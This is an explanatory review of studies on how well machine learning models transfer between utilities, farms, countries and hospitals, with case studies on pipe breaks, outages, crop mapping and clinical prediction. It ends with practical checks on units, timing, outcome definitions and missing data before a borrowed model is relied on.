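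Length has a similar effect. A long pipe breaks more often than a short one, partly because there is more of it to break, but it also costs more to replace. When Laven compared only pipes of similar length, the average AUROC was 0.78, which may be a fairer measure for a utility deciding where to spend. Among pipes that had broken in the previous five years, it was 0.61. The model could pick out the bad pipes but was not good at predicting which of them would break again.

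All six utilities also kept good records. Laven approached 27 organisations, of which 12 opened negotiations and six supplied fully usable data. The utilities that most need a borrowed model probably could not have taken part.

### Whether the break totals transferred

To plan repair crews, a utility needs the number of breaks as well as a ranking. Laven added up the predicted breaks in groups of pipes with the same utility, material, diameter range and decade of installation, and compared the totals with the actual breaks over the next five years. The R² was 0.99 (1 is perfect), and the average error was 18 breaks per group.

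Laven had first corrected the borrowed model's output with local break records, so this result doesn't show that a borrowed model can predict totals by itself. Isotonic regression replaced each raw probability with the break frequency observed among pipes with similar scores, and a scaling factor then allowed for pipes that break more than once. Laven set that factor separately for each utility, using the last two years of that utility's training data.

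A high R² is also easy to get here. Some groups of pipes are far larger than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correctly predict which groups have the most breaks. Simply predicting that each group would have as many breaks as in the previous five years gave an R² of 0.97. The average error, 26 breaks per group, is a better guide to what the model added.

The probabilities before correction also reveal little about transfer. They were poor for the borrowed model, but slightly worse for models trained on each utility's own records. The likely reason is that Laven gave breaks and non-breaks equal total weight in training, although only about 3.5% of pipes broke within five years. This weighting inflates every prediction, whether the model is borrowed or local. The thesis therefore does not show how far off a borrowed model's predicted totals would be at a utility with no data to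 correct them. At the break rates in the thesis, two years of records from 1,000 pipes would contain about 17 broken pipes, and chance alone could plausibly make that 10 or 25.

### More data from elsewhere

A utility with some records of its own can add other utilities' data to them. *Performance Evaluation of Pipe Break Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Vladeanu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six utilities. The researchers trained models for each utility on its own records, on all six sets combined, and on a sample matched to its mix of pipe materials. The outside data changed accuracy only slightly, and the number of breaks in the utility's own records mattered most. All four researchers worked for Xylem, which funded the study and was developing related services, though the result does not obviously serve the company's interests.

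The result may not hold for a small utility. According to Laven, the six utilities were American, had at least 36,000 pipes each, and had recorded between 500 and 22,000 breaks. A utility with 500 recorded breaks has much less to gain from other utilities' data than one with 20. Laven's own comparison is consistent with this, since adding five other utilities' records to those of a large utility raised the AUROC only from 0.871 to 0.889.

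Chen, Vladeanu and colleagues found that random forests were less sensitive to how much data was available. Laven reports that, on their ranking measure, the random forest's worst result at any of the six utilities was 0.73, compared with 0.54 for the boosted trees.

*Pipe Deterioration Modelling In Heterogeneous Water Distribution Networks* (Lombardini, Cappello and colleagues, 2026) applied the same inputs and the same four algorithms to networks in Northern and Southern Italy. Accuracy differed markedly between the networks with all four, and the researchers point to differences in how the pipes deteriorate, how the utilities operate and how good their data are. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe testing a model trained in the north on a southern network. The result suggests that a utility can't assume a method will work as well on its network as it did elsewhere,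 even if it retrains the model on its own pipes.

### When the sensors change

A burst detector predicts the next flow and pressure readings in a district and raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from the prediction. If the utility installs more sensors, it usually has to wait until it has enough data to train a new detector.

Researchers worked around this in three English supply districts, where the number of sensors rose from three to eight or ten. They copied the part of the model that handled an existing pressure sensor, used the copies for the new sensors, and trained the enlarged model on about a month of new data. Then they opened fire hydrants to imitate bursts. The original three-sensor models detected one of the three bursts, an hour late. The enlarged models detected all three within half an hour. In one district, a faulty sensor caused false alarms at about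 23% of burst-free readings, and removing it cut the rate to about 2%.

This was a move from one sensor layout to another within the same district, which is easier than a move between utilities. The work on real bursts is more relevant to a small operator. Across ten districts, the detectors caught between 17% and 100% of recorded bursts, and the two districts where they performed worst overall were mostly rural. The researchers suspect that many rural bursts go unreported. If so, some correct alarms there were counted as false, and the training data meant to show normal operation included bursts.

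### Power outages

Electricity models have a more mixed record. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, predicted outages in counties along the US East Coast from weather and tree cover, using records from 2018 to 2023. Many earlier studies had split their data at random, so a model could be trained on one county and tested on its neighbour on the same day of the same storm. The models looked strong with a random split. When the researchers left a whole state or storm out of the training data, accuracy fell substantially, and the models often failed to beat a simple average. Adding inputs from Prithvi WxC, a large weather model developed by NASA and IBM, gave small and inconsistent improvements, mainly for new states.

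Predicting the number of customers without power can mislead in a related way. Counties differ so much in population that a model can score well by learning which counties are large, which doesn't help in a county absent from its training data. Essus and colleagues therefore also tested models that predict the percentage of customers affected.

A month later, *OutageDiT* (Zhu, Qiu and Xie, 2026) reported a more encouraging result. A large model was trained on outage and weather records from every part of the United States except Michigan, then used in Michigan without further training. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that counts large misses heavily, was 164, compared with 176 and 177 for the leading entries in two forecasting competitions on Michigan data. The advantage was smaller for the worst outages, where its error was 258 and the best competitor's was 264.

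The two studies' results may differ partly because their models had different local information. OutageDiT's inputs include the previous 14 days of local outages, so it starts from the current state of the local grid, whereas the East Coast models used only weather and land cover. The tests also differed, since one required beating competition entries and the other required beating a simple average in every state.

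The researchers also gave OutageDiT the actual weather for the week it was forecasting, an advantage no utility will have. In their national tests, its squared error rose by 57% when they withheld the coming week's weather and calendar data. In the same tests, ranges that should have contained the true number of outages 90% of the time did so 84% of the time, and less often during major outages. Zhu and colleagues call this calibration problem the model's main limitation. It matters most to a utility deciding how many crews to call in before a storm.

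### Sparse meters

Other electricity studies come closer to the problem of a utility with few meters. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) presents a model that estimates voltages across a network when meters cover between 1% and 80% of it. The researchers trained it on twelve substations and tested it on three others. The model beat the alternatives on the new substations before it had any data from them, and further training on local data improved it. They attribute this transfer to one of the inputs, a map of which points in the network connect to which. The map supplies the main thing that differs between substations, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

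Enough local data can also make earlier training on other data unnecessary. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) trained models first on synthetic profiles of electricity use and then on real local records. Training on the synthetic profiles first reduced the error notably when there were two months of local data. With twelve months, the benefit shrank and in some cases became a slight disadvantage.

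### Why pipe models seem to travel better than hospital models

Shared physics helps a model transfer but is not enough by itself. Cast iron corrodes by the same physics in Hamilton and Amsterdam, and once Laven had translated the labels and units, a model from elsewhere ranked pipes almost as well as a local one. Wind also brings down branches in every state, yet the outage models transferred poorly. Their inputs did not include the condition of the poles or the distance from branch to wire. The voltage model did well on new substations because its inputs included the relevant local facts.

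Pipe models also have few inputs, and most describe the pipe rather than how people reacted to it. Nobody chooses a pipe's diameter because they suspect it is about to break, whereas a doctor orders antibiotics because they suspect sepsis. Human decisions still affect the data, but less obviously. Laven found that break rates peak at around 40 years of age and then decline for decades. Pipes don't get stronger with age, so utilities had probably already removed the weak ones. At a utility that has never replaced anything, an 80-year-old pipe may be much more likely to break than the model predicts, which would be a relationship shift. Utilities also define breaks differently, and only some count leaks on the small pipes that connect individual customers.

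The biggest reason may be how researchers score the models. Most of the pipe studies judge a model by how well it ranks pipes, which is reasonable when a utility has a fixed budget and works down a list. By that standard, the infection model that moved from Leiden to Genk also succeeded, even though its probabilities were inaccurate there.

A shared risk threshold worked no better for pipes than for sepsis. Laven set one threshold for all six utilities so that it selected 10% of the pipes overall. The figures in the thesis imply that it selected about 40% of Toronto's pipes and under 1% of Singapore's. It caught 81% of the pipes that broke in Toronto and 7% of those that broke in Singapore. When Laven set the threshold separately in each city, at a predicted risk of about 20% in Toronto and 2.5% in Singapore, the model caught 34% of the pipes that broke in each.

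## What happened when farm models moved

The same satellites photograph Nebraska and Romania, and they record both in the same units. A borrowed crop-mapping model should therefore avoid the inconsistent labels and units that hampered borrowed pipe models. But it can still be misled by differences in when the growing season comes. Many crops look alike on any one day, so the model tells them apart mainly by how they change over the season.

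### One crop classifier in 12 countries

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a released version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a satellite image model from NASA and IBM. Its developers trained it on a worldwide archive of unlabelled images, then used about 5,000 labelled samples from the United States to teach it to sort land into 13 classes, including corn, winter wheat, forest and open water. The model needs three images of a place, taken on different dates, to classify it.

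The researchers used the released model without changes, as most small operators would. They compared its maps of 37 areas in 12 countries with existing crop maps for the same years.

| Region | Areas | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Accuracy here is the share of pixels on which the two maps agree. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its true pixels that the model found with the share of pixels given its label that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over all classes, so a rare crop counts as much as forest.

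The model did worse in Canada than in South America, although Kolluru and colleagues describe the results as a decline with distance from the training data. Canada also had the lowest macro-F1, because a few kinds of land cover dominate there and the model missed the rarer crops. Accuracy varied within the United States too, from 0.84 around Kearney, Nebraska, to less than 0.5 around Dimmitt and Lubbock in Texas. The reference maps also contain errors. The European map is about 80% accurate, so even a perfect model would score well below 1 there.

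### The same fields in the wrong months

The study's central experiment separates the effect of season from that of place. The researchers chose eight places where they could get two sets of three images from the same year, one following the local growing season and one outside it. They ran the same model on both sets and checked both maps against the same reference map. Because the place, year and model stayed fixed, a drop in accuracy had to come from the images' timing.

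For each map, they recorded the mean confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen label, and the ECE, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They also ran each prediction 20 times with random parts of the model's last stage switched off (dropout) and computed the entropy of the averaged result, which is higher when the probability is spread over more labels. Each cell below gives the in-season value, then the off-season one.

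| Place | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.03 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.06 → 0.19 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
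| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.19 → 0.42 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Accuracy fell everywhere, and by a large margin in six places, while confidence fell much less. In Romania, the model's accuracy dropped by more than half, but its confidence barely changed. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in seven of the eight pairs. The exception was Thizy-les-Bourgs, where the second set of images was only mildly out of season and accuracy hardly changed.

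In the off-season scenes, between 12% and 51% of pixels were wrong even though the model's confidence was at least 50%. That is a low threshold, but these errors did increase outside the season. At Kearney, they covered 51% of the off-season map, while errors at any level of confidence covered only 16% of the in-season map. The model had labeled 39% of the off-season area "other" with a mean confidence of 0.77, and almost none of it belonged in that class.

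Off-season F1 scores fell most for crops, to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values, while classes such as open water, natural vegetation and built-up land kept 66% to 93% of theirs. Someone glancing at an off-season map would probably see the rivers and towns in the right places and conclude that the map was fine.

The dropout entropy rose in all eight pairs, and Kolluru and colleagues recommend it over ordinary confidence as a warning. This advice is less convincing because, in their own figures, ordinary confidence also moved in the right direction in all eight. Neither measure works as a fixed alarm. With either one, a cut-off strict enough to catch all eight off-season maps would also reject the same six of the eight in-season ones. Both measures might be more useful for comparing several sets of images of the same place, since both identified the right season every time.

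The eight pairs only partly support the study's conclusion that much of the apparent decline between continents was due to timing. They show that bad timing can do as much harm as a move to another continent, but not how badly timed the European images were. With in-season images, the two European places in the experiment averaged 0.50 and the four American ones 0.69. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the gap remains when the timing is right.

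### Two repairs without retraining

The first fix is to choose image dates that suit the local season. In 20 of the areas, the researchers tried 818 combinations of central date and gap between images. With in-season dates, mean accuracy was 0.49 when the images were 15 days apart and peaked at 0.60 at 75 days. Accuracy changed little for gaps between 45 and 90 days. The best gap was about 75 days for corn and soybeans and 90 for wheat and mixed cropping.

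This repair requires only some knowledge of local planting and harvest dates, which farmers have. But three images 75 days apart span five months, so the map isn't ready until around harvest. That is soon enough to order next year's seed but too late to respond to a poor season.

The second repair is to merge classes that the model confuses. Combining forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other" left 10 classes and raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average. The gain was 2 points in the United States and 19 in Canada. Merging classes can't lower accuracy, because it only turns some errors into correct answers, so Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, is a fairer test. Kappa improved in 35 of the 37 areas.

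The merger helps users who don't need to tell forest from wetland, but it does nothing for the smallholder programme, which needs to know where the maize is.

A better model also helped. Prithvi-EO-2.0 beat its much smaller predecessor by about 5 points in the United States and 10 in Europe, where it still scored only 0.40.

None of the study's 37 areas was in Africa or Asia, where smallholder farming is common. The model also uses pixels 30 metres wide. A one-hectare field covers about 11 of them, and several would straddle its edge. Smallholders' crops should therefore be harder to map than the study's figures suggest.

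### Maize yields in five African countries

Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, studied smallholders directly. Adjei used satellite images to predict the yields of 6,404 maize fields in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania from 2017 to 2022. The study compared ordinary satellite and rainfall measurements with two sets of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a large model summarises an image. One set came from the first version of Prithvi and the other from a model trained on everyday photographs. Combining each of the three inputs with three standard algorithms gave nine models.

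Adjei tested the nine models in two ways. Random cross-validation splits all the fields into five random parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other four. Leave-one-country-out testing trains on all the countries except one and tests on that one, as Laven did with utilities. The models' R² was 0.17 to 0.30 in the random test and −0.09 to −0.03 in the country test.

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a very simple rule that gives every case the average outcome of the test data:

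R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true yield of field i, ŷᵢ the predicted yield and ȳ the average. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than the average scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score, with no lower limit.

Rwanda shows how easily this happens. Its fields yielded an average of 3,993 kg per hectare, compared with about 2,500 in the other four countries. Predicting 2,500 for every Rwandan field gives a typical error of 2,392 kg, while predicting Rwanda's own average gives 1,874 kg. The R² from these errors is 1 − (2,392 / 1,874)², or −0.63.

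A model with a negative R² can still have learned something. R² compares a model with a simple rule that predicts the average of the test data, which a newcomer to a country may not know. In every country, the best models had smaller errors than a prediction based on the other countries' average. But many users do know their national average, and for them the headline figures are too favourable, because they are based on pooled predictions compared with the average of all five countries. When Adjei compared each country's predictions with that country's own average, the mean R² was between −0.47 and −0.63.

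The random split makes these models look better than they are, much as it did with the outage models. With every country in the training data, a model can score well by recognising which country a field is in and predicting roughly that country's average. Based on the country averages and spreads in the study, predicting the country average for every field would give an R² of about 0.27, nearly as good as the best model's 0.30. The models may therefore have learned little about why one field does better than another in the same country, even where they seemed to work.

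The Nigerian data are weak because few fields there had yields with exact locations. Adjei instead took average yields for administrative districts and attached each one to the centre of its district, so the satellite image showed whatever lay at that point, which might not have been maize. These 955 records make up 15% of the data and have the lowest average yield. The bad labels did not cause the failure, because R² was still negative, between −0.14 and −0.28, when Adjei repeated the country test without Nigeria, using the ordinary measurements.

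Adjei attributes the difference in prediction difficulty to differences in average yield between countries, since Rwanda and Nigeria were the hardest to predict while Kenya and Tanzania, whose yields are almost identical, were the easiest. This is plausible, but it leaves open why yields differ. If Rwandan farmers use more fertiliser or better seed, and this shows only faintly in satellite images, then the same image corresponds to a higher yield in Rwanda than elsewhere, which is relationship shift.

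The study is also a harsh test of Prithvi. Adjei deliberately gave it one summary image per season, although it is built to use several dates, and did not train it further on African data. The results show that Prithvi's ready-made embeddings do not remove the need to adapt the model.

### Yields in the Americas

American data are much richer, which makes it easier to see what depends on the inputs. In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted county yields from two kinds of input. The first was AlphaEarth, a set of Google DeepMind embeddings that summarise a year of satellite, climate and terrain data for every 10-metre square of land. The second was ordinary measurements of temperature, rainfall and how green the crops were at each stage of the season.

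Even in their mildest test, the researchers held out whole states in particular years instead of splitting the data at random. They then trained models on one half of the Corn Belt, eastern or western, and tested them on the other. Finally, they applied a US soybean model to Argentina. The table gives R² for random forests.

| Test | Crop | AlphaEarth | Ordinary measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out state-years | Corn | 0.78 | 0.79 |
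| East to west | Corn | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| West to east | Corn | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Held-out state-years | Soybeans | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| East to west | Soybeans | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| West to east | Soybeans | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| United States to Argentina | Soybeans | −2.13 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of input looked equally good in the mildest test, so nobody could have predicted from it that one would fail a few states away. Ma and colleagues suspect that AlphaEarth's embeddings carry too much information about location, since its developers also trained it to reproduce elevation and gravity and to match Wikipedia articles about places. A model can use such information to learn that one area has high yields, which doesn't help it predict yields elsewhere.

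The ordinary measurements lost accuracy too, and the R² of 0.27 for Argentina somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because it pools six years. Within single years, R² ranged from −0.29 to 0.30 and was negative in three of the six, so the model was probably better at distinguishing good years from bad than at distinguishing between counties.

Some regions are hard to predict even with a model trained there. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, Chakravarty (2025) moved models between seven US farming regions and often found a negative R² when a whole region was left out of training. For corn, the better of two models had a typical error of 23 bushels per acre when it was trained and tested in the Heartland region. The error rose to 56 when the Heartland model was used in the Prairie Gateway, a semi-arid region. A model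 trained in the Prairie Gateway did only moderately better there, with an error of 43. Chakravarty's explanations include irrigation, which the inputs did not record and which can give two counties with the same dry summer very different harvests.

### Crop maps across continents

Models that recognise crops seem to transfer to new places better than models that predict yield. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, collected about 300,000 labelled points from eight countries and trained models in one country for use in another. Their own model, CropNet, is a small network that identifies crops by how their colours change together over the season. They also trained a version on data in which they had artificially shifted or stretched the season and changed the brightness. The table gives accuracy in percent.

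| Trained in → used in | CropNet | CropNet, varied data | AlphaEarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| France → Belgium | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| France → England | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| United States → France | 87 | 88 | 62 |
| France → China | 80 | 83 | 40 |
| France → United States | 73 | 80 | 80 |
| United States → Australia | 87 | 88 | 46 |
| United States → Argentina | 74 | 75 | 29 |

Almost every method worked well when moved to a neighbouring country, so success there is little evidence that a method will work over a longer move. The varied data helped most when the source was France, which has a narrower range of climates than the United States.

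Bad timing may again partly explain AlphaEarth's poor results in the southern hemisphere. For CropNet, Tong and Wang shifted the southern data by six months to follow the local season. The AlphaEarth embeddings cover the calendar year, which splits each southern summer between two years. Timing can't explain the poor results in France and China, where the seasons match the source countries' much more closely.

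These accuracies come from favourable conditions. The researchers took most labels from the more reliable parts of existing maps and removed a 30-metre strip from the edge of every crop area. Removing the edges makes the labels cleaner, but it also deletes any isolated field less than 60 metres wide, and many smallholders' fields are that narrow.

Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, took models from the US Corn Belt to Vojvodina in Serbia, where farms average only 3.6 hectares. Further training on local labels was the most dependable method when the source and target were very different. They used 3,000 labelled points for this training. The Serbian survey collected six or seven points per field, so a programme that worked the same way would have to visit about 460 fields.

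### Diseased leaves, sick cows and soil

Models that recognise plant diseases from photographs have failed more completely than any of the crop maps. Many developers train them on laboratory pictures of single leaves. *AgriPath* (2026) reports that standard image networks trained this way had F1 scores above 96 out of 100 on laboratory pictures and below 7 on field pictures. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) found a similar drop, from 99 to 11. Training on field pictures and testing on laboratory ones gave a score of 32, which suggests that field pictures are better training data. In *AgriPath*, networks trained on both kinds scored 70 to 75 on field pictures.

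A grower is more likely to end up with a tool that is often right and often wrong, as in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026). The researchers trained 14 networks on 1,366 peach leaves from public image collections and tested them on 180 pictures from one commercial orchard. Twelve of the 14 did worse on the orchard pictures, and macro-F1 fell by 0.21 on average, or about a quarter.

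Models lost less performance when moved between farms with milking robots, which record much the same things on every farm. *Farm-Specific Effects in Predicting Mastitis by Applying Machine Learning Models* (2025) used data from four German dairy farms to predict mastitis, an udder infection. The researchers trained six models on three farms and tested them on the fourth. At one farm the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96, and at another no model exceeded 0.85. Four farms are too few to show why the results differed. Because the researchers added synthetic records of the rare sick cases to the training data, the predicted risks are probably too high on every farm, as they were in Laven's pipe models.

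Soil sensors provide a rare example of visible failure. These instruments estimate a soil's properties from the infrared light it reflects, using models built on large international collections of samples. *A soil property and spectral near- and mid-infrared dataset from cultivated fields* (2026) reports that these global models give systematically wrong values for soils that are scarce in the collections, but also flag such samples as outside their range. Soils from the Western Highveld, a South African grain region, are almost absent from the collections, and models built on local samples predicted their acidity, calcium and magnesium better. South African laboratories also routinely measure acidity in a potassium chloride solution, whereas the global models predict the values obtained in water or calcium chloride, a mismatch that the flags would not reveal.

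## Checking that local data mean what the model expects

Laven's pipe model lost accuracy because its input data contained inches and Dutch abbreviations, and the crop classifier lost more because its images came from the wrong months. An operator can find mismatches like these by comparing its records with the vendor's description of each input, even if it has no recorded outcomes. It should do this before anyone acts on a prediction.

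### What the vendor counted

The definition of the outcome should be checked first, since Epic and the Michigan researchers could disagree even about what sepsis was. Even a one-word outcome can depend on several decisions, as it does in ARMD-Predict, a set of models that estimate which antibiotics will work against a patient's infection, one to three days before the laboratory results arrive. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (*ARMD-Predict*, 2026) built the models from the records of four US academic medical centres. The outcome is whether the bacteria are "susceptible" to a drug, and the researchers counted "intermediate" laboratory results as resistant. They also used rules about which bacteria resist which drugs to infer 7.1% of the outcomes at East Carolina University (ECU) Health and 21.4% at Stanford. A hospital that counts intermediate results as susceptible would be judging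 the model against a different outcome.

The vendor's rule for including cases matters too. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studied a University of Michigan model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals, and excluded stays of under three days. A small hospital that ran such a model on every admission would also score short-stay patients, who were absent from the model's training data.

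An easy check is to apply the vendor's definition to last year's local records and count the cases. If the source operator had 30 cases per thousand patients and the local rate is one per thousand, either the condition is much rarer locally or the definition doesn't fit the local codes.

### Units

Suppose a city's model estimates a pipe's five-year risk of breaking from its diameter d in millimetres:

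logit(p) = −2 − 0.006 × d.

The small utility's register lists a main as 6 inches, which is 152 mm, so its risk should be 5.1%. The software reads the 6 as 6 mm and returns 11.5%, which looks reasonable. A 12-inch main should get 2.1% but gets 11.2%. If the whole register is in inches, the utility expects far too many breaks, and diameter barely affects the ranking. If only part of it is in inches, perhaps because the utility once took over a neighbour's network, the neighbour's pipes move up the replacement list only because of the unit error.

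A range check catches this error. No water main is 6 mm wide, and a rule that rejects diameters under 50 mm would catch any main up to 48 inches whose diameter was entered in inches.

Range checks miss a wrong value if a real patient could have it. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* describes laboratory records in which a glucose of 4.5 mmol/L (81 mg/dL, which is normal) appeared without its decimal point, as 45. Read as mg/dL, 45 is dangerously low, but some sick patients do have glucose that low, so a range wide enough to include them would also accept the error.

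This kind of error can arise in many ways in hospital data. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* reports up to six units for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, across its data sources. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* lists "??", "77" and "NULL" among the entries in the unit field, and notes that the conversion factor depends on the substance. Converting mmol/L to mg/dL requires multiplying by 18 for glucose and by 11.312 for creatinine. Names also vary. According to *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a single test for heart damage can have dozens of local codes at each hospital.

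Comparing whole distributions works better than checking values one by one. *BGLM* identifies an unknown laboratory code by sampling 1,000 of its values and finding the standard test whose values have the most similar distribution.

### Timing

Recent antibiotic use helps predict resistance, so Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues looked up the last antibiotic before each order for a culture (the test that grows bacteria from a sample). Their data gave the interval in whole days, so an interval of zero could mean the drug came before or after the order. The data also listed same-day records first, so a program that took the first row always picked the record closest to the order. At Stanford, 53.8% of orders appeared to follow an antibiotic on the same day, and the median time since the last antibiotic was 0 days. When they removed the same-day records, the median rose to 70 days.

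Many of those same-day drugs were probably a response to the infection the culture was for, so they would have made the model look more accurate in testing than it was, as antibiotic orders did with Epic's first sepsis model. Removing same-day records also discards antibiotics that did precede the culture that day. It doesn't fully solve the problem either, because same-day laboratory values and vital signs may still come from after the order, as Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge. They regard only a shorter list of inputs as reliably available when the doctor orders the culture.

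Inputs can also change after the model has used them. Ötles and colleagues ran the *C. difficile* model on live data for a year, then ran it again on the same patients' data from the research archive. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. For example, doctors had changed or cancelled medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could arrive up to a day after the result.

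The AUROC was 0.767 on live data and 0.783 on archived data, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of these mismatches probably did little harm. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers replaced live values with archived ones, one group of inputs at a time. In the first half of the study, replacing only the medication histories raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The team later switched from medication orders to records of doses actually given, which change less.

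A small hospital can do a simpler version by saving the inputs the model receives today and comparing them with the same patients' records a month or two later. Ötles and colleagues say most updates to the archive happen within 30 days of discharge.

### Inputs nobody measures locally

ARMD-Predict started with 677 candidate inputs but could keep only 610 across the four hospitals. The dropped inputs included vital signs, which were missing from UT Southwestern's data. ARMD-Predict removed these inputs at every hospital instead of filling them in where they were missing, so none of the 23 main models uses temperature or blood pressure.

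All four are academic centres, and a rural hospital would probably lack more than 67 of the inputs. Unlike the developers, it also can't remove an input from a model that someone else has trained. It can ask the vendor for a version without the missing input, or at least ask what value the software inserts in its place and how much accuracy falls when every patient gets that value. Vendors can run this test on their own data. *Preserving Informative Presence* describes such a test of an early warning score, which still beat the standard scores when its only inputs were age and vital signs.

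### How the software fills blanks

In ARMD-Predict, a patient with no earlier antibiotic on record gets a value of 99,999 days since the last one. If a local system wrote 0 instead, a patient who had never had an antibiotic would appear to have taken one that day. This mistake is realistic, since the laboratory records in the acne study used 0 to mean "no result".

Software often treats a blank field as "no". *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records showed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. According to public health data, the true figure for adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or stadium without the provider being told. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would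 jump without any change in patients' health.

Such differences can ruin a model even when the patients are identical. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two inputs that carry the same information. Suppose one hospital records smoking on the doctor's form and almost never on the nurse's, and another does the reverse. A model trained at the first hospital relies entirely on the doctor's form. At the second, that field is nearly always blank, so the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone. With other combinations of inputs, it can do far worse.

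The paper also gives a way to correct linear models using only the ratio between the two sites' shares of non-blank values for each input. This correction assumes that blanks occur at random and that the sites are otherwise the same.

### When a blank is a clue

Blanks are often not random. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a patient whose doctor never measured their cholesterol, probably because they seemed at low risk of heart disease. The missing result then suggests that the patient's risk is low. The timing of a test can also be informative, since a blood test at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied records from two Boston hospitals and found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, when and how often doctors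 ordered the test predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted intensive care deaths within 12 hours using only how often staff took each measurement and how many measurements were missing. The AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the actual values. Black and Hispanic patients had fewer blood pressure readings than white patients after adjustment for severity of illness, so measurement patterns reflect more than clinical need.

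Testing habits differ between hospitals, so a missing test result may not mean the same thing where a model is borrowed as where it was built. If the laboratory closes at night, "not tested" may mean only that the patient arrived at night. Groenwold simulated a change in testing habits with 20,000 simulated patients, about half of whom had no test result, mostly those at lower risk. A model with a flag for "not tested" had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had everyone's result, because the flag also captured what doctors had noticed but not written down. When results were instead missing at random, the flagged model's AUROC fell to 0.541. When everyone was tested, its AUROC was 0.663, but its calibration intercept was −0.467, meaning that it predicted risks that were too high, because it treated being tested as a sign of higher risk.

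Zhou and colleagues, on the other hand, show that flags for missing values can make a model safer to move. Their proof covers blanks that are random or depend only on recorded facts, as when a form puts a question only to patients over 65. Groenwold's blanks depended on the doctor's unrecorded judgement. Flags are therefore fairly safe when the blanks come from paperwork, but risky when they come from a doctor's suspicion. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) likewise found in simulations that flags sometimes helped but did harm when missingness depended on the outcome.

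Removing all information about testing habits may not help. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) reports a trade-off between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy after testing habits change, but models that ignored the timing of tests also tended to do poorly after the change. For each input, the local operator can compare the share of its patients who have a recorded value with the share at the source operator. A large gap is a reason to check whether the model uses the fact that a value is missing to make its predictions.

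### Sensors that look healthy

A range check catches the 6 mm pipe because that value is impossible, but it misses a dead pressure sensor that keeps sending its last reading of 4.2 bar, which is a normal pressure. When a main bursts nearby, the burst detector still receives 4.2 bar and raises no alarm. Hospital software that fills in a normal result for an untested patient creates the same problem.

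To find a dead sensor, the utility has to look at readings over time. Real pressure falls in the morning when people shower and recovers at night, so a long run of identical values is suspicious. The surest test is to open a nearby hydrant and see whether the reading changes.

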